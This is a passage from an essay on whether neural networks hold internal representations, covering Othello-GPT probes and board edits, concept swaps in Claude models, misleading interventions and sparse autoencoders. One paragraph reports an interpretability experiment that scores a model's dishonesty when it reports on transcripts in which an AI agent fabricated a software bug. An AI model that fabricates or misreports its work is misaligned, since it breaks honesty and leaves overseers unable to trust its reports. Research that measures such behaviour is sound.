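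The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games ranked a legal move first 99.99% of the time, and the version trained on championship games did so 94.83% of the time, compared with 6.71% for an untrained network. To test whether Othello-GPT had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the network still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time in games it had not seen. Some of the positions in those games might have come up in training, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board. But the network received only the moves, and it could not have memorised those sequences.

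Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes on the version trained on random games were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Slightly more powerful non-linear probes were wrong just 1.7% of the time at the best layer, but about 26% of the time on an untrained network. This comparison works much like a control task, showing that the probe could not work out the board through its extra power alone.

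To test for use, they edited the encoded board. They picked a square and adjusted the activation vector in small steps until the probe classified that square differently:

x ← x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

In this formula, p(x) is the probe's output, B′ is the desired board, L measures the difference between them and α sets the step size. They repeated the edit at successive layers, because each layer also uses unedited activations from earlier moves and would otherwise partly restore the original board.

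If Othello-GPT uses the encoded board, its predictions should now fit the rules for B′. If B′ allows ten legal moves, for example, its top ten predictions should be those ten. Across 1,000 test cases, the unedited predictions averaged 2.72 errors against B′, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. The edits reduced the average to 0.12. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

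This is strong evidence that the network uses the information, because changing one square can make several moves legal or illegal at once, and the network got nearly all of them right.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description of what the network encodes. They trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for linear probes trained on "black", "white" and "empty".

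The earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. Whether a disc is black depends on both whether it belongs to the player about to move and which player that is, and a linear probe cannot combine these two facts as required. The non-linear probes could, so they were probably computing a small part of the result themselves. A simple probe can therefore fail even when the network encodes the relevant information in a simple format.

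The right directions also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's colour in the encoded board by adding a single vector at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Using the "empty" direction to remove a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

But they also found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the network often settled on the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one in which the whole board could first be read correctly. This may be because most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so the network can use shortcuts that don't need the full board. Editing the encoded board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors. The network probably has more than one way to find legal moves. An edit can show that one of them affects the output, but not how much the network relies on it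 in an ordinary game.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using a method that needs no labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar board features, so the original result is not limited to one architecture. These findings show that the models carry information about the board, but the evidence that they use it still comes mainly from the editing experiments.

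### Evidence from large language models

Othello-GPT is small and has only one task, so it can't tell us much about the models people use every day. Lindsey and colleagues did a similar experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and when they replaced the model's internal features for Texas with those for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

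The most extensive recent evidence comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, who mostly studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change to the activation vector h at one token would affect the final layer at that token and at all later ones. They then averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

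J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Combining this matrix with the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Adding a little of the "spider" direction, for example, makes the model more likely on average to write "spider", immediately or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens.

Gurnee and colleagues defined the directions by their effects on output, so the "spider" direction can, predictably, make the model write "spider". The more informative experiments involve words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" at the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations and left everything else unchanged, the model answered "6".

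They repeated this on 50 questions that also required an unstated intermediate step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to the predicted one in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swaps of the intermediate step, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, such as "8" for "6". This suggests that the model identifies the animal before it computes the number of legs. It also counts against the possibility that the "spider" direction might contain a trace of "8" and that the swap works by changing the answer directly, since both kinds of swap should then take effect at the same depth.

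#### Most of what a probe finds may not drive the answer

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues built a more conventional probe direction for each intermediate concept. For China, for example, they averaged the activations from prompts that implied China without naming it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split each direction into the part that a combination of 25 lens directions could reproduce and the remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variance.

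They then swapped each part separately on 90 questions. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. When they also held the relevant lens directions at their original values, the effect of swapping the remainder fell to 6%. Most of the remainder's effect seems to have come from later layers using it to rebuild the concept in the lens directions. So a probe direction can be a good guide to whether a model has inferred "China" even if most of that direction has little direct effect on the answer.

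#### The same information can matter for one task and not another

Gurnee and colleagues also gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages in various languages, without naming the language, and asked different kinds of question about them. For a Spanish passage, they replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence.

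The lens showed the language's name about equally often in all of these tasks, so a readout alone would not have revealed the difference. The model must still use some information about the language to continue in Spanish, but it evidently uses other states to do so. We therefore need to ask both whether a network uses the information and which state it uses for a given task.

A similar test used text with line breaks at a regular width. Sonnet 4.5 broke the lines in about the right place when it continued the text, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the number directions had no effect. When someone asked how many characters were in a line, numbers did appear. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties then changed the answer from "46" to "65".

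In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to write. In the most severe version, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step dropped to near zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions and on judgements of sentiment and grammaticality barely changed.

They also tested whether training could make a model use new states. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it, without any interruption, on transcripts in which an AI agent had fabricated a software bug. The training lowered its average dishonesty score when reporting on the work from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the bug as real. Removing 176 lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score back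 to 0.22. Removing the same directions from the original model made no difference.

#### How far the results hold up

Some of the experiments were less successful. In one, Gurnee and colleagues swapped a concept such as "France" for "China" and checked whether the same swap gave the right capital, language and continent. Across four categories, the predicted answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The lens only has directions for single tokens, so it may miss how the model represents some concepts.

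Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the second Othello paper, to review the work. Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, found it persuasive and reported that his team had replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. The multilingual results replicated and the effect on what the model reported was weak but positive, but the experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed. He thinks mistakes by his team or the model's weaker abilities could explain the failures.

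The questions with an intermediate step are the most important case. On Qwen, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy. The representation of "Paris" may be close to that of "France" plus a general direction for capital cities, so the model could combine "something French" with "a capital" without first identifying the country. He finds this explanation unlikely for the Claude models, because in their middle layers the intermediate swaps worked better than the answer swaps. However, the clearest evidence that large models reason through intermediate representations currently comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

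### When interventions mislead

An intervention on a state can change the output as predicted even if the network doesn't normally use that state. In the toy network, A = x, B = 0, C = x and y = 2B + C, so x reaches the output only through C, but setting B to a nonzero value would still change y.

Suppose a researcher overlooks C and proposes that A + B represents x. A probe would support this, because A + B always equals x. To test the proposal, she runs the network with x = 3, which gives A = 3 and B = 0. She then replaces the value of A + B with its value from a run with x = 5, while keeping A − B at 3. This requires setting A = 4 and B = 1. The output is then 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, as she predicted.

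But the proposal is wrong. The intervention worked because it made B equal to 1, which never happens in an ordinary run, and so activated a normally dormant path to the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda found similar effects in real language models, including in experiments on factual recall.

Erasure would support the same wrong conclusion as the probe and the swap. Setting A + B to 0 while keeping A − B at 3 gives A = 1.5 and B = −1.5. The output is then 2 × (−1.5) + 3 = 0, as if the network had lost the information about x.

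Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion can include even explanations that researchers would want to accept. They also argued that the examples in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. The toy example still shows that a correct prediction isn't conclusive, but not how often experiments go wrong in this way.

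In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Grant and colleagues found that common intervention methods often push activations outside their normal range. They argue that some of these changes are harmless, because later layers don't respond to them, while others activate hidden pathways and produce behaviour that the network would not normally show. To reduce the risk, they propose adding a penalty during the search for an intervention, which keeps the altered activations closer to natural ones.

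As a further precaution, researchers can copy whole states as well as single directions. If the researcher with the toy network copied both A and B from the run with x = 5, she would get A = 5 and B = 0. The output would stay at 3, and she would know her proposal was wrong. Geiger and colleagues point out that an interchange intervention uses only values that the network produces for actual inputs.

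This doesn't guarantee that the whole network ends up in a normal state, since that state combines parts of two runs. Sometimes we can check by comparing it with an ordinary run. In the addition example, copying the partial sum from 4 + 5 + 6 into 1 + 2 + 3 should leave the later layers in much the same state as running 4 + 5 + 3. If those layers look very different, the intervention has probably done something unintended.

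These concerns affect the Othello results only slightly. A dormant pathway would be very unlikely to produce the correct set of legal moves for board after board. The edits to impossible boards need more careful interpretation, because no ordinary game could put the network in those states. They show that later layers can combine the encoded squares freely, but not that the network ever needs to.

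The concerns are more serious for Gurnee and colleagues. Their swaps exchange two directions within a single run, so the result may be a vector that no ordinary input would produce, especially at double strength. But a swap that simply disrupted the model should not have left it writing fluent Spanish while answering other questions as though the passage were in French. Activation patching, which swaps whole states, also gives their findings some support. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, and patching showed that the same depths mattered for the calculation.

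## Could the behaviour be explained as well without representations?

Someone could accept that editing Othello-GPT's encoded board changes its moves, and still think another kind of account would explain the behaviour just as well. Perhaps networks mostly retrieve memorised answers, or rely on a collection of narrow tricks. Or perhaps saying that activations stand for things adds nothing to a description of how they cause other activations.

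### Look-up tables

A system that uses a look-up table finds its input in a list and returns the output stored beside it. Yetman notes that such a table can reproduce any finite function that a system could compute by processing representations. The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine now known as Blockhead that holds intelligent conversations by searching a database of all possible exchanges.

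Language models can't be Blockheads, because there are too many possible sequences of text to store. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Millière and Buckner add that language models have a limited capacity to memorise, and that they produce text that does not appear in their training data. A more serious version of the hypothesis is that a model stores a huge but incomplete table of patterns from its training text.

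Some well-known descriptions of language models seem to explain their behaviour without representations. Bender and colleagues (2021), for example, wrote that language models work by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". Yetman points out that this could just mean that models combine tokens according to how those tokens occur together in text. That describes the task, which a model could do with or without representations. The description competes with representational explanations only if it means that the model draws its outputs from a stored table.

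A look-up table should fail on inputs it doesn't contain. A multiplication table that goes up to 12 × 12, for example, doesn't contain the answer to 13 × 12. So Othello-GPT's success in games with an opening absent from its training data is evidence that it doesn't use a look-up table.

Yetman's other example is an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022) on a GPT model trained only to predict text. They gave the model 60 colour codes with their names, such as [255, 165, 0] for orange. These all came from one part of the colour spectrum, and the model then had to name colours from a different part. The correct name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time.

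The model could have seen those codes and names together during training, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the colour space. Each code now went with a different name, but the distances and directions between colours stayed the same. The model did just as well, at 36%. When they shuffled the pairings at random, which destroyed the structure, it scored 13%.

A model that relied on remembered pairs should have done much worse after the rotation. The score of 36% may look low partly because the scoring was strict, with "wine" counted as wrong if the listed name was "dark red". The gap between 36% and 13% suggests that the model was using the relations between the colours. However, this evidence comes only from the model's answers and does not identify an internal state that encodes those relations.

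### Approximate retrieval and compression

A defender of the look-up table explanation could say that the retrieval is approximate. Yetman describes an English–French translator that compares words by their pairs of adjacent letters. If it has stored only "cat" (*chat*) and "kitten" (*chaton*), it translates the new word "kitty" as *chaton*, because "kitty" shares three letter pairs with "kitten" (ki, it and tt) and none with "cat".

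Yetman replies that this is a form of representational explanation, because the translator compares the input with stored representations of its features.

The writer Ted Chiang's comparison of a language model to a "blurry JPEG" of the web suggests another way to explain new outputs without representations. A JPEG doesn't store every detail of an image, so the program that opens it fills in the gaps. Training a model to predict better also trains it to compress better, because an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gave probability p. If the model gives every actual next token a probability of one half, for example, it can compress the text to one bit per token. Yetman accepts the comparison, but argues that compression may be how a model forms its representations.

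These replies make it too easy to show that a model has representations. By Yetman's conditions, the translator's stored entries probably represent something, since they carry information about letter pairs that the translator uses to handle new words. But the entries represent spelling, and nothing in the translator represents kittens. It would translate "kitchen" as *chaton* too, because "kitchen" shares three letter pairs with "kitten" (ki, it and en).

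Someone who calls a language model a fuzzy look-up table could agree that it represents spelling patterns but deny that it has states that stand for the things we mention when we explain its answers, such as animals, colours or the subject of a sentence. Compression doesn't settle whether a model has such states. A zip program compresses a novel by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier ones, and it has no states that stand for the people in the story.

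It is therefore more useful to ask whether a network represents the particular thing an explanation mentions than whether it represents anything at all.

### Narrow heuristics

A network could generalise beyond its training data without having the representation we want to attribute to it, because it might rely on rules of thumb that work only in familiar conditions. Millière and Buckner describe a sophisticated sceptic who thinks that language models do well on cases similar enough to their training examples but fail to generalise reliably beyond them. In support, sceptics point out that trivial changes to the wording of a problem can make a model's performance collapse.

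A clear example comes from a standard test of language understanding, in which a model reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence follows from it. As Yetman recounts, McCoy and colleagues (2019) showed that BERT relied partly on the simple rule that a sentence follows if all its words appear in the premise. By this rule, "The doctor paid the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor". The rule worked on the usual test sets because sentences that share their words with the premise often follow from it. BERT failed when McCoy and colleagues tested it on examples designed to break the rule.

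If we had explained BERT's earlier success by saying that it represented which sentences follow from which, we would have been wrong. But BERT may still have had relevant representations, since a state that tracked shared words and guided its answers could have represented word overlap. Yetman argues that whether such a state explains robust behaviour depends on the range of conditions we care about. It would explain BERT's scores on the usual tests but not a general grasp of English.

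Simple heuristics can't explain everything language models do. Suppose a model has only seen sentences in which the verb comes right after its subject. "Agree with the nearest noun" and "agree with the subject" then fit the training data equally well. They differ for "The keys to the cabinet", where the first rule gives "is" and the second gives "are". Millière and Buckner report that models trained this way can still make the verb agree with its subject when many words separate the two, which the nearest-noun rule can't explain.

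#### Orbits without gravity

The same problem arises for models of the physical world. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets. By Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The model's predictions were very accurate. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether it had learned anything like this law.

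The researchers used what they call an inductive bias probe. They give the trained model a small amount of data on a new task and look at how it extrapolates, whereas an ordinary probe tries to read information from activations. If the model had organised what it learned around Newtonian mechanics, it should have needed little data to learn to predict the forces on the planets, but it did poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its force predictions, they found a nonsensical law. They concluded that the model behaved as if it had learned heuristics specific to its original task.

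*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted even when the transformer was as large as GPT-2 and trained on 20 billion tokens. It contrasts Kepler, who found curves that fit the planets' paths, with Newton, who found the force that explains them. A model can predict where a planet will be next by continuing a curve, without representing any forces.

So the experiment counts against the claim that the model represents gravity, but not against the claim that it represents positions or the shapes of orbits. The difference matters in practice, because Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on inductive bias probes also did better when fine-tuned on other tasks that depended on the same laws.

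### Why behaviour can't settle it

Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, whose partner calls as she leaves work and asks her to pick up their children from school. She has never driven there from work. If she comes home with the children, she may have used a map, on her phone or in her head. But she may also have tried every road until she found the school, or taken every right turn out of habit, in a city where that happens to lead there.

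If she comes home without them, she may still have had a map. The map might have been inaccurate, roadworks might have blocked every route, or she might have been distracted. Performance alone, good or poor, doesn't prove whether someone has the underlying ability.

More observations would help. If we close one of the right turns, a driver with a good map should find a detour and a driver who only turns right should get stuck. But if Maha gets through, we could still suppose her rule was "turn right, or left if the road is closed". We can keep adding exceptions to fit anything she does. At some point the list of rules becomes so long and arbitrary that the map is a better explanation, but we would be choosing the map for its simplicity, because both explanations fit the behaviour.

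This also limits the argument against look-up tables. The colour study and Othello-GPT's performance on unseen openings make simple retrieval very implausible, but Yetman accepts that behaviour alone can't show that a system uses representations. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out, as in the experiments that edited Othello-GPT's board.

### Dynamics and bare mechanism

Some explanations do look inside the system and still leave out representations. The philosopher Tim van Gelder gave a famous example in 1995, using the device with which James Watt kept steam engines at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball on the end. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, which partly closes the steam valve and slows the engine down. If θ is the angle of the arms and ω is the engine's speed, then

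d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r · dθ/dt

where n depends on the gears, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and r depends on friction. Together with an equation for the engine, this describes how the governor works. It doesn't need to measure the speed, compare it with a target and calculate a correction.

Van Gelder denied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. The two continuously affect each other, and a given angle corresponds to a particular speed only once the system has settled. He suggested that some cognition might work this way too.

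People who disagree can point out that the angle of the governor's arms carries information about the engine's speed and that the valve responds to that angle. If a rusty hinge held the arms too low, the engine would run too fast, and an engineer might naturally say that the governor was registering the wrong speed. By Ramsey's standard, though, the arms look like a relay.

Van Gelder's main reason doesn't transfer well to language models. When a transformer processes a token, each layer affects the later layers but not the earlier ones, so there is no continuous loop like the one between the arms and the engine. We can still describe the process as a system changing step by step:

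xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Fₗ(xₗ)

Here xₗ contains the vectors for all the tokens at layer l, and Fₗ is whatever that layer adds to them. If we know every F, this description predicts the output exactly. No representational explanation is as accurate, so we need a reason other than accuracy to want one.

One reason to include representations in the explanation is that a claim about content lets us predict a model's behaviour without doing the calculation. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiment with "spider" and "ant", someone with all the weights could have predicted the new answer by running the model. Someone who knew only that the swapped states stood for spiders and ants could also have predicted it, from the fact that ants have six legs. The model's equations don't provide that shortcut unless we also say what the states stand for.

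Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, give a different argument against representations. They say that people who build a traditional computer program decide what its symbols mean, but nobody assigns meanings to the activations in a neural network. Researchers then assume that the network has learned symbols for itself, an assumption that, in their view, comes from a philosophical picture of the mind and has no technical basis. They also note that nobody could yet break down a network's activations into clear, explainable steps.

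Engineers might reply that they often successfully reuse one network's activations for another task. Beckmann and colleagues answer that this makes the activations representations for the scientist, but doesn't show that they are representations for the network. They are right, which is why intervention experiments matter.

Beckmann and colleagues' other points are weaker. Since 2023, researchers have traced explainable steps in at least some behaviours of large models. They also object that one can't perfectly recover an image from the activations it produces, but a street map leaves out most of a city and still represents its streets. An internal representation also doesn't have to be a symbol like those in a traditional program, so someone could accept much of Beckmann and colleagues' criticism of treating representations as symbols and still think networks have states that stand for things.

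A further objection is that a state's content, or what it is about, may have no effect on behaviour even if the state itself does, as *Rethinking intelligence* argues in its abstract. In the spider example, the numbers in the activation vector change the output, and the later layers have no separate access to real spiders. Describing the state as "about spiders" can still help us predict which changes will have which effects. *Rethinking intelligence* likewise says in its abstract that representation might be an important concept for explaining how AI systems behave, even if content has no causal power.

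A mechanistic explanation can include representations. Rabiza describes mechanistic explanation as identifying the parts of a network that matter, such as neurons, circuits or patterns of activation, and working out their roles. One of those roles could be to represent something. A mechanistic explanation competes with a representational one only if it describes every role without mentioning representational content.

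### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A case where the thing represented has not yet appeared is a good test of the value of representational explanation. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They considered two hypotheses. The model might improvise, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and looking for a suitable word at the end, or it might choose the rhyme first and write a line that led up to it.

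If the model was improvising, there should be no sign of the rhyming word until near the end of the line. If it was planning, the word should show up internally before the line began, and changing it there should change the whole line. Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. (A feature here is a direction in the model's activations, which researchers label partly by looking at the text that activates it.)

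They then intervened at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they added "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green", even though this didn't rhyme.

The first line mentions a carrot, so the "rabbit" feature might have been active just because the two words are associated. But that wouldn't explain what happened in the interventions. The "green" state might also just have made the word "green" more likely in general, but the model wrote a sentence that made sense with "green" at the end instead of writing the word straight away. In the "habit" version, too, the words changed well before the rhyme.

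One can describe this without the word "represents", by saying that a certain state made the model likely to build up to a certain word and end the line with it, but this description gets its detail from the planned word. Without that word, we would have to list separate effects on each word of each possible line. The state also doesn't simply relay something the model has just read, since the text so far doesn't contain "rabbit".

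Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they investigated, and couldn't tell whether the model sometimes improvised or their method missed some plans. The method also depends on sparse autoencoders or similar tools, which may not give stable results. Using a Qwen model, Nanda's team failed to replicate a later Anthropic experiment on poetry. Lindsey and colleagues' result is good evidence that one model sometimes plans a rhyme, but it doesn't show that language models generally plan what they write.

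### Judging the explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose criteria for choosing between explanations of neural networks. Some of these measure how well an explanation fits the data. Accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observations it was designed to explain, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to new ones. They also value simplicity, and regard an explanation as better if it is hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve the balance between its accuracy and its complexity:

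hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Acc(E) is the accuracy of explanation E, and k(E) is a measure of its complexity. A list of all the weights is perfectly accurate but enormously complex. A list of rules for Maha's driving gets more accurate with each exception added for a particular road, but also more complex. A representational explanation will usually be less accurate than the list of weights, so it must be much simpler to be worth having.

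Representations are supposed to be especially good at explaining several things at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this co-explanation and measure it by comparing the probability of all the observations together with the product of their separate probabilities:

CoEx(E) = log [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))]

Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that changing a certain state in a language model will change its verbs from singular to plural, and a 50% chance that it will change "it" to "they". If separate heuristics control the verbs and the pronouns, the chance that both will change is 25%, and the co-explanation is zero. If a single representation of number controls both, they should change together or not at all, so the chance that both will change is 50%, and the co-explanation is log₂(0.5 / 0.25), or 1 bit. The single-representation hypothesis is also riskier, because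 it would be wrong if only one changed.

By this standard, the evidence from large models is mixed. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another, the answers to several related questions often failed to change together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also criticise current circuit explanations, which identify the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, because researchers mostly study circuits one at a time and pay little attention to how they fit together. Representations were attractive in Yetman's squirrel example because one explanation covered many cases, and interpretability researchers most need stronger evidence that their explanations do the same.

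The rhyme experiment does better on some of the other criteria. The planning hypothesis could easily have failed, since researchers might have found no sign of a rhyming word in the model's internal state at the line break, or changing that word might have had no effect. The hypothesis also correctly predicted what would happen when researchers inserted a word the model had not chosen. The claim that a state stands for "green" would also be hard to adjust to fit a line that ended in "habit".

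In other cases, representational explanations have added little or nothing. Language models memorise some passages from their training data word for word. If a model recites a software licence that it has seen thousands of times, memorisation explains this, and adding that the model represents copyright law explains nothing more.

Researchers have also found components called induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat what came after it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that models seem to reuse them for many tasks, so these heads explain a range of behaviour. But the explanation is mostly about copying. It requires states that track tokens and their positions, whether or not the model represents what the tokens mean.

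Sometimes a claim about content leads to a clear prediction that turns out to be wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann, in work that Yetman discusses, trained probes to distinguish true from false statements using the activations of LLaMA, an earlier language model from Meta. The probes were between about 72% and 97% accurate. If they had found a representation of truth, they should have stayed accurate on negated versions of the same statements, but their accuracy fell sharply, and some did worse than chance. The probes had picked up something that went along with truth in the original statements but not reliably in the negated ones.

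## Can the representing parts of a network be picked out without arbitrariness?

Researchers who claim that part of a network represents something have to say which part. They could divide a layer's activations in countless ways, so they need a better reason for choosing one division than that it gave the result they wanted.

### Why single units are poor candidates

Units seem like natural first candidates for the representing parts, because the network's design already separates them. But one unit often responds to several unrelated things. If a unit is active for both cats and cars, we can't tell from its activation alone which of them is in the picture.

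A layer with two units shows how this can happen. Suppose the network has to keep track of two quantities, x and y, and the layer computes

h₁ = x + y
h₂ = x − y

If x is 3 and y is 1, the activations are 4 and 2. But h₁ is also 4 if x is 1 and y is 3, so nobody could work out x from h₁ alone, and the same goes for h₂. The layer still encodes both quantities, since

(h₁ + h₂)/2 = x
(h₁ − h₂)/2 = y

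The vehicle for x is therefore a direction in which both activations rise together. An experimenter who treated h₁ as a vehicle and raised it from 4 to 6 would change x from 3 to 4, but would also change y from 1 to 2. Raising both activations by 2 changes x from 3 to 5 and leaves y unchanged.

Geiger and colleagues describe a real network of this kind. It had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A simple algorithm for this task checks each pair for a match, then checks whether the two answers agree. Researchers couldn't find groups of units that corresponded to these steps, but they found the steps after rotating the axes of the activation space, much as (h₁ + h₂)/2 does in the example.

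A layer can also encode more properties than it has units. Suppose a two-unit layer encodes three properties along directions 120° apart: (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). A later unit can detect a property by taking the dot product of the activations with that property's direction. If only the first property is present, the three dot products are 1, −½ and −½, and units that replace negative sums with zero will output 1, 0 and 0. If the first two properties are both present, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so each of the two registers at half strength. The scheme works well if the properties rarely occur together.

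In what researchers call superposition, a layer represents more properties than it has axes. Larger layers have much more room for this, because two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular and barely interfere with each other. Williams and colleagues explain that researchers proposed superposition after finding that single units respond to unrelated things. If it is common, rotating the axes won't be enough to separate the properties, because there are too few axes.

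### Are vehicles always directions?

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces, which are lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents. In its simplest form, every property has its own direction. The design of neural networks gives some reason to expect this. Each unit starts by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so it can read a property with its own direction in a single step. Experiments also fit the hypothesis, such as those that change the represented colour of an Othello disc by adding one vector to a network's activations.

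However, some properties don't fit on a line. Engels and colleagues found that a group of directions in GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle, according to Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. If we number the days from 0 to 6, a circle could place day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Moving three days forward is then a rotation by three-sevenths of a turn, whichever day we start from. Neither coordinate is enough by itself. For example, days 1 and 6 have the same first coordinate.

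It isn't obvious whether this counts against the hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues describe such encodings as multi-dimensional but still linear, presumably because the circle lies in a plane. They say that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites the same line of research as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. The disagreement seems to be mostly about terminology.

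Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, provide a clearer exception. Geiger and colleagues report that Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained some of these to repeat sequences of symbols. The trained networks encoded each symbol as the direction of a vector and the symbol's position as the vector's order of magnitude. Suppose the magnitudes for the first three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. If A comes first and third, the value along A's direction is 1.01. No direction stands for "A comes third", so a linear probe would struggle to find that fact even though the network uses it.

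Geiger and colleagues also cite two 2026 papers, by Karkada and colleagues and by Wurgaft and colleagues, on more complex geometries that models develop naturally. But an encoding that looks non-linear may turn out to be linear. Othello-GPT's encoding of the board looked non-linear until someone probed for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find a direction only for a property that someone has thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are a popular way to search for directions without choosing the properties in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which takes an activation vector x from the network under study and computes

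f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The entries of f are called latents, and there are usually many more of them than there are units in the layer. The function σ prevents negative values and helps keep most latents at zero. Each latent has its own direction, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x by adding up the directions of the active latents. Leaving out an extra term that some versions use, training minimises

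L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty for using too many latents, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. After training, researchers look at the passages of text that activate each latent and try to describe what they have in common.

A sparse autoencoder's training loss does not depend on what later layers do with the activations x, so the autoencoder could score just as well on activations that the rest of the network ignored. The directions it finds are therefore only candidate vehicles of representation, and researchers still need interventions to show that the network uses them.

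#### Complete and indivisible units

Some researchers hoped that a large enough sparse autoencoder would find a network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units can't be broken down further). They tested for completeness and atomicity.

To test whether a sparse autoencoder's set of latents is complete, researchers compared autoencoders of different sizes, from 768 to 98,304 latents, for the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They added latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Some latents made it worse because they repeated information already in the smaller autoencoder, which was then counted twice. Others improved it by adding information the smaller autoencoder had missed.

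Larger autoencoders might solve this problem, but they can also combine features that the network represents separately. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one might learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. If S(f) counts active latents, the penalty for a blue square falls from 2λ to λ, and the reconstruction is equally good. Training therefore favours a "blue square" latent even if the network keeps colour and shape separate.

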